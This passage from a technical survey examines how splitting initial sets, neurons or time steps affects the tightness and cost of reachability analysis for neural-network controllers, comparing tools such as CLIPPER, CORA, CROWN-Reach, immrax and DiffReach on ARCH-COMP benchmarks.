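Variables that are known exactly at the start can become uncertain later. For example, a double integrator with the controller u = −0.5p − v might start with a velocity of exactly zero and a position in [2.5, 3]. After one step, the position has a width of 0.375 and the velocity has a width of 0.25, because the controller has responded to the position. Both values depend only on the initial position, so the true set is a slanted line segment. Splitting the initial position into ten pieces covers this segment with ten small boxes. Splitting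 at step 1 instead means dividing a two-dimensional box, which takes 100 cells of the same size, most of which contain no reachable state.

For a partitioner that splits only the initial set, the relevant dimension is the number of variables that are uncertain at the start, plus the number of unknown constants, such as the vehicle's mass. If the partitioner splits later sets, every axis along which the computed set has spread can add to that dimension. A grid over the whole state space has to cover every axis, however well the initial state is known. If only two of the space station model's 270 variables were uncertain at the start, a 10 × 10 grid on the initial set would take 100 runs of the propagator, or about 42 minutes.

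## Reaching the same tightness with fewer cells

Since the excess shrinks like N^(−p/n) as the number of cells N grows, the time needed to reach a target excess E is roughly

τ · (E₁ / E)^(n/p)

where E₁ is the excess without splitting and τ is the computing time per cell. A remedy can lower the exponent n/p, the starting excess E₁ or the time τ, and these are worth very different amounts. With 12 state variables and a propagator of order 1, halving E₁ divides the number of cells by 4,096, while halving τ only halves the time. With two state variables, halving E₁ divides the number of cells by four. A tighter propagator can therefore pay off in high dimensions even if it is a thousand times slower per cell.

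### Splitting only some axes

If the partitioner cuts only s of the n axes, the exponent falls to s/p. The excess from the uncut axes remains no matter how finely it cuts the others.

The 15 × 15 position grid on the navigation task is a partition of this kind. *Closing the Loop* also runs immrax on the Unicycle benchmark, with the initial set split into only two cells along the heading axis. Splitting heading is sensible there because the car starts about 10.5 units from its goal. Over that distance, an uncorrected heading difference of 0.01 radians, the initial set's width in heading, moves the car sideways by about 0.1, which is twice the set's initial width in position.

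The Unicycle run was inconclusive, as were the runs on the navigation task. CLIPPER proved the Unicycle property in 79 seconds with the same two cells. It can bound several steps jointly and split again at later times, while immrax carries a box from one step to the next.

Results are more encouraging for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, present a propagator called DiffReach and split only the roll, pitch and yaw angles. Cutting the range of each angle once makes eight cells, whereas cutting all 12 variables once would make 4,096. The angles are good candidates for splitting because they enter the equations of motion through sines and cosines, whereas position does not affect the plant's rates of change.

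On runs up to five times longer than the standard ones, splitting the angles lowered the share of runs whose computed set became infinitely large from 42% to 24%. At the longest horizon, the median volume of the computed set fell from 18.6 to 6.2 times that of the sampled set. These medians exclude the infinite sets and therefore cover different runs with and without splitting, so the real improvement may be larger or smaller.

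A change of variables can remove an axis without leaving any excess. In the adaptive cruise control benchmark, a car follows another that brakes. The position and speed of each car are uncertain at the start, which makes four uncertain variables out of six. The controller and the safety condition depend on the two positions only through the distance between the cars. Replacing the positions with that distance leaves three uncertain variables, so splitting each axis into ten pieces makes 1,000 cells instead of 10,000.

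Decomposition goes further and divides the plant into subsystems with few variables each. Sidrane and Tumova (2024) explain in *TTT* that a tool can then grid each subsystem finely without the exponential growth of a grid on the whole state. With k intervals per variable, two subsystems of six variables each need 2k⁶ cells instead of k¹². A neural network controller that reads the whole state makes this difficult because it connects the subsystems. The analysis of one subsystem must then treat the other's variables as a disturbance, and splitting does not remove the excess that a disturbance adds to the reachable set.

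### Splitting only the boundary

A partitioner could also ignore the interior of the initial set, which lowers the exponent to (n − 1)/p. This is valid only if no interior state can end up on the boundary of the reachable set.

*Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) gives two conditions that guarantee this. The stronger one is that the map from initial to final states is a homeomorphism, meaning that it is continuous, sends no two initial states to the same final state, and has a continuous inverse. The boundary of the input set then maps exactly onto the boundary of the output set. The weaker condition is that the map is open, meaning that it takes open sets to open sets. Every boundary point of the output set then comes from the boundary of the input set, although some boundary points of the input set may map to the interior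 of the output set.

Bai Xue, a co-author of the paper, had already used the first condition with others for ordinary differential equations. The solutions of such an equation cannot cross or merge if its right-hand side is well behaved, so the condition holds automatically. A plant whose network updates the control continuously belongs to this class. A loop with discrete steps may violate the condition. For example, a loop that folds [0, 1] in half and stretches it back to its original length at each step sends both ends to 0 but the midpoint to 1. An analysis of the boundary alone would return only the state 0 and miss every other reachable state.

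Liang and colleagues study networks without a plant, where the method's conditions are restrictive. A homeomorphism needs as many outputs as inputs, which few controllers have. Their openness result covers networks whose layers never get wider and whose activations always increase. This excludes ReLU, which is flat for negative inputs, and most controllers, which widen from a few state variables to dozens of neurons. The closed loop suits the method better because it maps n state variables to n state variables.

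For the double integrator, the test is simple. If the network's output changes at a rate a with position and b with velocity, the determinant of the one-step map is

1 + b − 0.5a

For the controller u = −0.5p − v, the determinant equals 0.25. A network that imitates this controller might have a between −0.6 and −0.4 and b between −1.1 and −0.9, which puts the determinant between 0.1 and 0.4. Since it cannot be zero, no two states in the box lead to the same next state, and the boundary is enough. If b ranged from −1.3 to −0.7, the determinant could be zero and the test would fail.

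*Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (2022) estimates this determinant with interval arithmetic and notes that the estimate is coarse. When the test fails on the whole set, a tool can apply it to smaller pieces. Interior states where the determinant cannot be zero map to the interior of the output set, so the tool can drop them and analyse only the boundary and the remaining pieces.

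Liang and colleagues also require the safe set to be simply connected, meaning that every closed curve in it can shrink to a point without leaving it. In the plane, this excludes a safe region with an obstacle in the middle, which is necessary because a reachable set could surround the obstacle while its own boundary stayed safe. In three dimensions, the condition is too weak. The space around a ball is simply connected, since a curve can slip past the ball, but a reachable set can still enclose the ball. An extra check can rule this out for an obstacle in one piece. If any part of the obstacle lies outside the smallest box around the computed boundary sets, the reachable set does not enclose it.

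Even when all the conditions hold, cutting the 2n faces of the box with k pieces per axis gives 2n·k^(n−1) pieces, which is fewer than the kⁿ cells of a full grid only if k is greater than 2n. With 12 state variables, k must be at least 25, which gives too many pieces for any computer to handle.

### Propagators that allow larger cells

The largest reductions in E₁ come from keeping the dependence between control and state. For the double integrator, a propagator that uses only the control range has an excess of 0.75 in position after one step. Lowering this to 0.01 takes 75 pieces per axis, or 5,625 cells. Linear bounds substituted into the plant's equations are exact on a single cell.

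Everett and colleagues found the same effect in experiments with a real network. The simulation-guided method of Xiang and colleagues, which splits the network's input set but keeps only a control range, had an error of about 70,000 over five steps. Its error was 44 times that of the linear method without splitting, and it took about 50 times as long to run.

DiffReach keeps the dependence on the initial state over many steps by representing each reachable set as an affine function of that state plus an interval for the remaining error. When it bounds the network, it gives the upper and lower lines the same slope, so the result has the same form and the next step can use it directly. According to Shen and Chou, related tools such as CROWN-Reach first convert the set to plain intervals, which discards the dependence.

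Bounding ReLU with parallel lines can give a tighter or looser range than the usual choice. For x − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], parallel lines give [−1, 0.5], while a lower line of slope 0 gives [−1, 1]. For x + ReLU(x) on the same interval, parallel lines give [−1.5, 2], while a lower line of slope 0 gives the exact range, [−1, 2].

Tighter bounds on the plant's dynamics can also reduce the number of cells needed, though the gain is harder to judge. On Unicycle, CLIPPER normally encloses a term such as speed times the cosine of heading in one pair of linear bounds. *Closing the Loop* compares this with bounding the cosine and the product separately and then combining the bounds. At step 15, the separate bounds gave a reachable set with 3.3 times less volume, but took 88 seconds instead of 12.4.

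Whether splitting would have been faster depends on how much of the computed width is excess. If all of it is excess, a propagator of order 1 needs about 3.3 cells for the same reduction in volume, which takes 41 seconds. If half of the original width is excess, it needs about 18 cells and nearly four minutes.

Raising the convergence order p lowers the exponent. A tool can do this by replacing linear bounds with higher-degree polynomials, but the number of coefficients then grows quickly. The table shows this for 12 state variables. Its values apply to a smooth loop and a tool that carries the polynomials from step to step and bounds their range tightly at the end.

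| Degree | Order | Factor in cells for half the excess | Coefficients per state variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64 | 13 |
| 2 | 3 | 16 | 91 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 455 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 6,188 |

If computing time is proportional to the number of coefficients, degree 2 takes seven times as long per cell as degree 1. Starting from the same excess, degree 2 needs a quarter as many cells after one halving and a sixteenth as many after two, so it takes less time overall from the second halving on. In practice, multiplying long polynomials takes more time than this proportion suggests. DiffReach stops at degree 1, with an optional term for curvature over time, because a graphics processor (GPU) works best on small arrays of fixed size. A ReLU kink inside the cell reduces the order to 1, whatever the degree.

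### Splitting neurons instead of states

Splitting neurons gives at most 2^m cases, where m is the number of unstable neurons, so the number of cases depends on m instead of n.

Each case is harder to bound than a box because it adds a condition such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ both lie in [−1, 1] and the verifier must compute a lower bound on a neuron's output, ReLU(x₁ + x₂). In the case where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the split makes the ReLU linear, so the output equals x₁ + x₂. CROWN minimises this sum over the whole box and gets −2, although the condition rules out any value below zero. This bound is worse than the one CROWN gets without the split.

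β-CROWN, an extension of CROWN, brings the condition into the bound. It subtracts β(x₁ + x₂), where β is any number that is not negative. Under the condition, this can only lower the function, so the minimum over the box is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1 the minimum is 0, which is exact. The verifier searches for good values of β for all split neurons at once, which adds to the time per case.

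Neuron splits remove only the error that comes from the network. If the plant is linear and the tool bounds the whole horizon jointly, there is no other error. In most benchmarks the network's error is minor, which is why CLIPPER's rule never chose a neuron split on the standard problems.

The image-based braking system looks like a better case for neuron splits. Its image generator takes new random inputs at every step, so bounding three steps jointly involves 14 inputs, and its network is far larger than the standard controllers. *Closing the Loop* suggests that the cells it left unresolved will need neuron splits, but CLIPPER's rule did not choose any on this system either.

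### Trimming cells with linear bounds

Bisection treats both halves of a cell as undecided, although the linear bounds may already have settled most of it. A verifier can use these bounds to remove the settled part without running the propagator again. CORA did something similar for networks without a plant by repeatedly enclosing the inputs that might still be unsafe.

Take the double integrator with u = −0.5p − v, and suppose that positions below 0.68 are unsafe at step 2. The propagator draws a new box at step 1, where the velocity is at least −1.5. The position at step 2 is therefore at least

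0.5625p + 0.375v − 0.75

for an initial position p and velocity v. The lowest value on the initial box is 0.563, so the first run proves nothing about the box as a whole. But every initial state where the expression is 0.68 or more is already safe. The others all have p below 2.709 and v below 0.063. The verifier draws a smaller box around them, runs the propagator again and repeats.

| Run | Initial position | Initial velocity | Lower bound at step 2 |
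|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [2.5, 3] | [−0.25, 0.25] | 0.563 |
| 2 | [2.5, 2.709] | [−0.25, 0.063] | 0.635 |
| 3 | [2.5, 2.580] | [−0.25, −0.131] | 0.668 |
| 4 | [2.5, 2.522] | [−0.25, −0.217] | 0.682 |

The fourth run completes the proof. Bisecting the same box along the position axis takes five cuts and 11 runs.

Trimming shortens an axis only if the linear bound varies along that axis by more than the shortfall, which is the gap between the safety limit and the lower bound. In the first run, the shortfall is 0.117, while the bound varies by 0.281 along position and 0.188 along velocity, so both axes shrink. With more state variables, the shortfall tends to grow because every axis adds to the excess, but the variation along any one axis stays the same. On a large cell in high dimensions, trimming may therefore remove nothing until several ordinary splits have reduced the shortfall. Trimming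 saves many of the later splits but does not change n or p.

### Refining in time

Part of the excess comes from drawing a new box at every step, and a tool can remove that part without splitting the state. For the double integrator, bounding two steps jointly gives the exact position interval, [0.688, 1.031], with one cell. With a new box at step 1, cutting the position axis into k pieces leaves an excess of 0.25/k, so reducing the excess to 0.01 takes 25 cells. Joint bounds lower E₁. For a smooth loop, they also preserve a propagator's order of 2 over several steps, because they avoid the wrapping effect, which has order 1.

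Each joint query takes longer the more steps it covers. Sidrane and Tumova choose the number automatically from a time budget:

1. Bound step 1 from the initial set, then step 2 from the initial set, and so on, adding one step each time.
2. After each query, estimate the time per step from the slowest query so far, and multiply it by the length of the horizon.
3. When this estimate exceeds the remaining budget, stop lengthening the queries.
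4. Cover the rest of the horizon in jumps of nearly equal length, each starting from the last set of the previous one.

For example, with a horizon of ten steps, the search might stop at a four-step query. The algorithm then covers the remaining six steps in two three-step jumps rather than one of four and one of two. The long queries come first because excess from early steps has the most time to grow.

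The tests used a pendulum, a cart with a rotating actuator, and a car with two different controllers. The car results compare single steps, a hand-tuned schedule, and the automatic one. The width ratio is the computed width divided by the width of the box around a million samples, summed over all steps.

| Car controller | Schedule | Width ratio | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons | Single steps | 1.88 | 10.3 |
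| 100 neurons | Tuned by hand | 1.31 | 400 |
| 100 neurons | Automatic | 1.28 | 117 |
| 200 neurons | Single steps | 1.85 | 11.1 |
| 200 neurons | Tuned by hand | 1.30 | 378 |
| 200 neurons | Automatic | 1.29 | 131 |

For the first controller, the automatic schedule cut the excess from 0.88 to 0.28 of the sampled width. A grid with order 1 over four uncertain variables would need about 98 cells to match that reduction. If each cell took as long to analyze as the whole set, the grid would take 17 minutes, compared with two minutes for joint queries.

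The worst case is much less favourable. Sidrane and Tumova use a mixed-integer program, which encodes each unstable ReLU with a binary variable. With m such variables per step, a query over T steps can take time proportional to 2^(mT), which is exponential in the number of steps and unstable ReLUs rather than in the number of state variables. A larger budget does not guarantee a tighter result, since the schedule is a heuristic.

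Bounding several steps jointly sometimes tightens the sets only slightly. Shen and Chou compared DiffReach with CROWN applied jointly to ten steps of a randomly initialised network that served as the plant. CROWN's sets were only slightly tighter, and DiffReach was about 100 times faster. If wrapping causes little of the excess, the time is better spent on more cells. A tool can also combine joint bounds with splitting by running the same schedule on every cell.

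### Processing many cells on a GPU

A GPU reduces the time per cell but changes nothing else. One run of a propagator on a small network uses only a fraction of the processor, so more cells add almost no time until the processor is full. In one test by Shen and Chou, splitting the initial set into eight cells reduced the volume of the computed reachable set by 70% and took 2.3 times as long as using a single cell.

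They also tested larger numbers of cells on a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables. Ten of these variables, the joint velocities, are uncertain at the start. The widths are for the region that the tip of the arm can reach in 100 steps.

| Cells | Width in x | Width in y | Total time (s) | Time per cell (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.841 | 1.226 | 0.053 | 53 |
| 64 | 0.812 | 0.976 | 0.119 | 1.9 |
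| 512 | 0.735 | 0.900 | 0.385 | 0.75 |
| 100,000 samples | 0.480 | 0.626 | 1.094 | |

The time per cell fell by a factor of 70. But 512 cells are too few to halve all ten uncertain axes, which takes 1,024. For ten variables and order 1, the formula predicts that 512 cells lower the excess by 46%. The excess measured against the samples fell by 29% in x and 54% in y. The processor was also nearing capacity, since going from 64 to 512 cells more than tripled the total time.

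A speed-up by a factor S allows a grid with k pieces per axis to split log S / log k more axes in the same time. A factor of 70 allows six more axes with two pieces each, three with four pieces, or fewer than two with ten pieces. If the number of axes n stays the same, the cells can instead be S^(1/n) times narrower along each axis. For S = 70, this is 8.4 times narrower with two state variables but only 1.4 times with 12.

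Speed also cannot make up for a large E₁. immrax also runs on GPUs and was slightly faster than DiffReach on the 12-variable quadrotor, but it tracks plain intervals, and in up to 95% of the runs its sets grew until the numbers overflowed. Its results were still very loose with the initial set split into 64 cells, as one would expect if 64 cells make each axis only 1.4 times narrower.

As the number of state variables grows, the time for a single cell increases far more slowly than the number of cells. The 25 seconds for the space station model with 270 state variables are for one cell, since Everett and colleagues label that run Reach-LP, their name for the method without splitting. They plot two of the 270 variables and report no error, so the example shows that the propagator can handle a system of this size but doesn't show whether the reachable sets are tight.

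Shen and Chou report tightness for a swarm of six quadrotors with 72 state variables. One run over 100 steps took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 for a single quadrotor, and the computed sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in position as the sampled ones. The initial positions and velocities are uncertain, so there are 36 axes to split. Cutting each axis once would create 69 billion cells. At 0.75 milliseconds per cell, the fastest rate on the robot arm, a propagator of order 1 would need more than a year and a half to reduce the ratio from 1.37 to about 1.19.

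## How much tightness each unit of computation buys

Researchers usually measure computation by running time or by the number of propagator calls. Running time is how long the user waits, but it depends on the computer and the quality of the code. Counting calls avoids this problem, but it leaves out the partitioner's own running time and any difference in speed between propagators.

### Measuring tightness

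The usual measure of tightness is the final-time area or volume of either the union of the cells' sets or the smallest box around that union. Harapanahalli and colleagues measure the union in their double-integrator test and the box in their vehicle test.

For the double integrator with the controller u = −0.5p − v, the true reachable set after five steps is a slanted parallelogram with an area of 0.00024, and the smallest box around it has an area of 0.00054. The area of a union of many small sets can approach 0.00024, but any single box containing the reachable set must have an area of at least 0.00054.

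The next table gives the outer box after five steps for a propagator that encloses the state in a new box at every step. The initial box again has p in [2.5, 3] and v in [−0.25, 0.25].

| Cells | Position width | Velocity width | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.180 |
| 4 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0.050 |
| 16 | 0.175 | 0.087 | 0.015 |
| 64 | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.0054 |
| 256 | 0.068 | 0.034 | 0.0023 |
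| 1,024 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.0013 |
| True set | 0.033 | 0.017 | 0.00054 |

Using four times as many cells always halves the excess width here. The first fourfold increase reduces the area by a factor of 3.6, but the last reduces it by a factor of only 1.8, because by then about two-thirds of the computed width belongs to the true set. A partitioner can therefore look inefficient when the computed set is close to the true set, even though it removes excess at the same rate as before.

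Volumes are also hard to compare across plants. Making a set 10% narrower along every axis reduces its volume by 19% with two state variables, 47% with six and 72% with 12. Taking the n-th root of the volume ratio corrects for this by giving the average change per axis, but it doesn't show how each axis changed. A set that becomes half as wide in speed and twice as wide in position has the same volume as before but may now touch an obstacle.

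For a proof, the reachable set only has to be tight enough to miss the unsafe set or fit inside the goal. A standard quadrotor benchmark has 12 state variables, but its specification concerns only the altitude, which has to settle between 0.94 and 1.06. To prove this, the final altitude interval can be at most 0.12 wide, however wide the set is along the other 11 axes. Tool competitions therefore count proofs and record how long each one takes.

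### Five methods on the double integrator

Harapanahalli and colleagues ran five methods, each at a faster and a slower setting, on the same double integrator with the same network and the initial box above. The table gives the average runtime over 100 runs and the area of the union after five steps.

| Method | Setting | Runtime (s) | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction-guided | Tolerance 0.1, D_p = 3, D_N = 1 | 0.079 | 0.10 |
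| Contraction-guided | Tolerance 0.05, D_p = 6, D_N = 2 | 0.833 | 0.0075 |
| ReachMM | D_p = 2, D_N = 2 | 0.259 | 0.15 |
| ReachMM | D_p = 6, D_N = 2 | 1.466 | 0.0090 |
| Reach-LP, uniform grid | 4 | 0.212 | 0.15 |
| Reach-LP, uniform grid | 16 | 3.149 | 0.010 |
| Reach-LP, greedy simulation-guided | 55 calls | 0.913 | 0.53 |
| Reach-LP, greedy simulation-guided | 205 calls | 2.164 | 0.088 |
| ReachLipBnB | Tolerance 0.1 | 0.956 | 0.54 |
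| ReachLipBnB | Tolerance 0.001 | 3.681 | 0.012 |

Contraction-guided splitting was faster and gave tighter reachable sets than every other method at both settings. The fairest comparison is with ReachMM, the group's earlier method, which makes all its splits at the start. With the same maximum depths, splitting adaptively took 43% less time and made the set about 9% narrower per axis. Compared with the uniform grid, it took about a quarter of the time and made the set about 13% narrower per axis.

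Harapanahalli and colleagues describe the uniform grid's settings, 4 and 16, as numbers of partitions, but they are probably pieces per axis, which would make 16 and 256 cells. The runtime rises 15-fold between the two settings, close to the 16-fold increase in cells that this reading implies. If the slower setting had only 16 cells, each would have taken about 200 milliseconds, whereas the greedy method took 11 to 17 milliseconds per call with the same propagator. Counting pieces per axis would also explain why 16 cells took only 0.26 seconds in Everett and colleagues' own test, without assuming a difference in solver speed.

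The greedy simulation-guided method gave much looser sets than the uniform grid. With 205 calls, it left an area of 0.088, while the grid reached 0.010 in about 1.5 times the runtime. With 55 calls, it took four times as long as the grid's faster setting and still left an area more than three times as large.

One reason is that each bisection discards the result for the cell it splits, so 205 calls leave only 103 cells. A more important reason is probably that the controller draws the states together, so the greedy method can leave few cells large. With the linear controller and a 4 × 4 grid, each cell's set is 0.15 wide in position after five steps, but the centres of all 16 sets lie within 0.025 of one another. The sets overlap almost completely, so any cell that stays large determines the size of the union. If a quarter of the initial box were still a single cell, its set would have an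 area of 0.045, three times that of the box around all 16 sets. The greedy method splits one cell at a time, so the area stays large until it has split every large cell.

These reasons do not explain the whole gap, because 55 calls leave 28 cells, which should be enough to match a 4 × 4 grid. A poor choice of axis to split may account for the rest. With the linear controller, the computed widths after five steps depend twice as strongly on the initial width in position as on the initial width in velocity. The initial box is equally wide along both axes, so the longest-side rule would not favour position.

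The developers of the winning method chose the settings and ran the test, and they used a single plant with two state variables. They also ran each method at only two settings, which is little evidence of how the methods compare at other time budgets. The uniform grid took 15 times as long at its slower setting as at its faster one and reduced the area 15-fold. This matches the theory for a propagator of order 1 in two dimensions, where the area is inversely proportional to the number of cells as long as most of it is excess. ReachLipBnB reduced the area 45-fold in 3.9 times the runtime, probably because computing its Lipschitz constants takes equally long at any tolerance. It came last at the faster setting but nearly matched the uniform grid at the slower one, so the ranking could change again with a minute of computing time.

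### Why the first splits help most

For a propagator of order 1 in two dimensions, splitting the initial set into 16 cells should reduce the excess area 16-fold, but in a test by Everett and colleagues it reduced Reach-LP's error 47-fold. The first splits can exceed the asymptotic rate because wide sets loosen the network bounds, which in turn widen the next sets. Splitting weakens this feedback, so the sets grow more slowly at every step.

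For example, suppose that the unsplit set grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, while cells a quarter as wide grow by a factor of only 1.1. After five steps, the unsplit set is 7.6 times as wide as the initial set, and each cell's set is 0.4 times as wide as the initial set. Each cell's set is therefore 19 times narrower than the unsplit set, although the cell started only four times narrower. Cutting the cells to a quarter of their width again might lower the growth factor only to 1.05. The sets after five steps would then be five times narrower than with the first split, which is close to the asymptotic factor of four.

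The linear controller has no unstable neurons, so its first splits get no such bonus.

### More cells or a better propagator

The same computing time could instead go into a tighter propagator. On the double integrator, Reach-LP on 16 cells gave tighter reachable sets than one run of the semidefinite-programming method and was more than a hundred times faster. With more state variables, whether splitting or a tighter propagator works better depends on the benchmark, as seen in the results of ARCH-COMP, a yearly tool competition.

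*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes how five tools performed on 12 continuous-time benchmarks, all on the same hardware. The table lists the benchmarks on which at least one tool split the initial set. Each entry gives the number of cells and the runtime of a successful proof. A "1" means the developers mention no split, and a dash means the tool did not prove the property.

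| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 1 (3.8 s) | 1 (0.6 s) | 12 (11 s) | 1,400 (99 s) | – |
| TORA, ReLU | 1 (9.7 s) | 12 (2.8 s) | 240 (232 s) | 1 (25 s) | – |
| TORA, sigmoid | 1 (6.0 s) | 1 (5.3 s) | 1 (0.5 s) | 384 (118 s) | 1 (0.02 s) |
| TORA, tanh | 1 (3.2 s) | 1 (7.5 s) | 1 (0.4 s) | 768 (64 s) | 1 (0.02 s) |
| Unicycle | 1 (8.1 s) | 1 (10 s) | 21 (16 s) | – | – |
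| Double pendulum, less robust | – | 225 (67 s) | 72 (2,399 s) | – | – |
| Navigation, ordinary | Recursive (423 s) | 640 (129 s) | – | – | – |
| Navigation, robust | 1 (2.0 s) | 25 (21 s) | 1 (5.2 s) | Number not given (405 s) | 225 (42 s) |
| Quadrotor | 1 (30 s) | 1,024 (3,485 s) | – | – | – |

TORA is a cart on a spring, and a rotating weight steadies the cart. Its three rows use different controllers. The double-pendulum row covers only one of the two controllers because the property does not hold for the other.

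The number of cells needed depends heavily on the propagator. On the single pendulum, which has two state variables, two tools needed no split, while NNV used a 35 × 40 grid. On the double pendulum, JuliaReach's bounds were tighter than CROWN-Reach's, so it needed only a third as many cells. But it took about 33 seconds per cell, compared with 0.3 seconds for CROWN-Reach, and the whole proof took 36 times as long.

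On the quadrotor, using a better propagator was faster than splitting. CORA proved the property in 30 seconds with no reported split, using polynomial zonotopes, which can represent curved sets. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes with 1,024 cells. Only the three positions and three velocities are uncertain at the start, and CROWN-Reach cut each position into eight pieces and one velocity into two. Cutting all six into eight pieces would have made 262,144 cells.

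Changing the controller can affect the number of cells needed as much as changing the tool does. On the navigation task, CROWN-Reach needed 640 cells for the ordinary controller and 25 for the robustly trained one.

The runtimes do not include the effort of finding a good partition. Most of these grids are fixed, with different numbers of pieces per axis for each benchmark, so someone had to choose them. CORA's developers also tuned its parameters for each benchmark. A user with a new plant would have to repeat this work. Coarser grids might also have worked on these benchmarks.

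immrax's results are for a slightly different problem. It lets the network update the control continuously, while the other tools hold the control constant between sampling times. With continuous updates, the single-pendulum controller violates its specification, so no amount of splitting could have proved it.

When a tool failed on the full initial set, its developers sometimes proved the property for a smaller one, whose size gives a rough idea of how many cells the full set would need. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor property in 11 seconds for a box a hundredth as wide as the full set along each of the six uncertain axes. Covering the full set would take 10^12 such boxes. CORA proved the cart-pole benchmark, in which a moving cart balances a pole, for a box 40% as wide as the full set along four axes. Covering the full set would take 81 such boxes, or about five and a half hours at 241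 seconds each, if the outer boxes are no harder to prove than the central one.

Sasaki and colleagues published the 2026 results in July. The competition used the same 12 benchmarks, but NNV did not take part. CORA's time on the ordinary navigation controller hardly changed from the year before. JuliaReach's developers reworked its polynomial libraries, which Sasaki and colleagues say made some benchmarks notably faster.

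### The discrete-time comparison of 2026

In September 2026, *Closing the Loop* compared CLIPPER with five other tools on discrete-time versions of these benchmarks. Each version replaces the plant's continuous motion with Euler steps, which multiply the current rate of change by the step length. The table gives runtimes in seconds for the four tools that support all 12 instances, and a dash marks an inconclusive run.

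| Benchmark | State variables | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – |
| TORA, ReLU | 4 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | – |
| Unicycle | 4 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – |
| Attitude Control | 6 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| Navigation, ordinary | 4 | 865.1 | 265.1 | – | – |
| Navigation, robust | 4 | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | – | – | – | – |
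| Spacecraft docking | 4 | – | – | – | – |
| TORA, sigmoid (false) | 4 | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 0.8 |
| TORA, tanh (false) | 4 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 0.7 |
| Single pendulum (false) | 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Airplane (false) | 12 | 14.6 | – | 61.1 | – |

CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 instances, CORA eight, immrax seven and CROWN-Reach four. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, which encode the whole problem as a mixed-integer program, support only four of the instances and solved all four.

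These counts include four instances whose specifications are false. Because a false specification can't be proved, a tool gets credit on those instances for computing reachable sets. On the other eight, CLIPPER proved six specifications, CORA five, immrax three and CROWN-Reach one.

One of the proofs also conflicts with the published description of its benchmark. For TORA with the ReLU controller, the appendix gives Euler steps of one second and requires the cart to stay within [−2, 2]. With those steps, the cart's position under the printed equations is below −2.3 at the third step from every initial state, whatever the controller does. The tools may have analysed a version with shorter steps.

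CORA produced the tightest final set on six instances and CLIPPER on two, although CLIPPER solved more instances. CORA was 3 to 14 times faster on the three instances with a turning vehicle (Unicycle and the two navigation tasks), where CLIPPER has to split more to make up for its use of boxes. CLIPPER did better on Attitude Control and Airplane, two of the larger plants, where CORA's runs were inconclusive.

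The comparison may understate what the other tools can do. CLIPPER's developers ran it, and they had to change the source code of CROWN-Reach, which has no discrete-time mode. They checked the settings against each tool's own competition scripts. But on the cruise-control benchmark, they had to represent CORA's sets less precisely than its script does, because the original setting made CORA crash.

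In the 2025 competition, CORA and CROWN-Reach each proved seven of the eight benchmarks whose discrete-time specifications hold, including the quadrotor, so the discrete-time failures on the quadrotor do not mean that it cannot be verified. However, Euler steps can change the loop's behaviour. The pendulum property and the two TORA properties that are false in discrete time are true in continuous time with the control held constant between samples.

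No tool proved the docking property in the 2025 competition either. A spacecraft starts between 70 and 106 metres from its target along each of two axes, with a speed of up to 0.28 metres per second along each, and has to stay below a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. At the nearest corner of the initial set, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the highest initial speed is 0.396. A box around the whole set would violate the limit as soon as its velocity bounds widened by about 0.005 metres per second. JuliaReach proved the property after its developers halved the range of initial velocities, which lowers the highest initial speed to 0.198. Cutting the full velocity range into four boxes of that size would not provide the same margin, because each box would still include a corner where the initial speed is 0.396.
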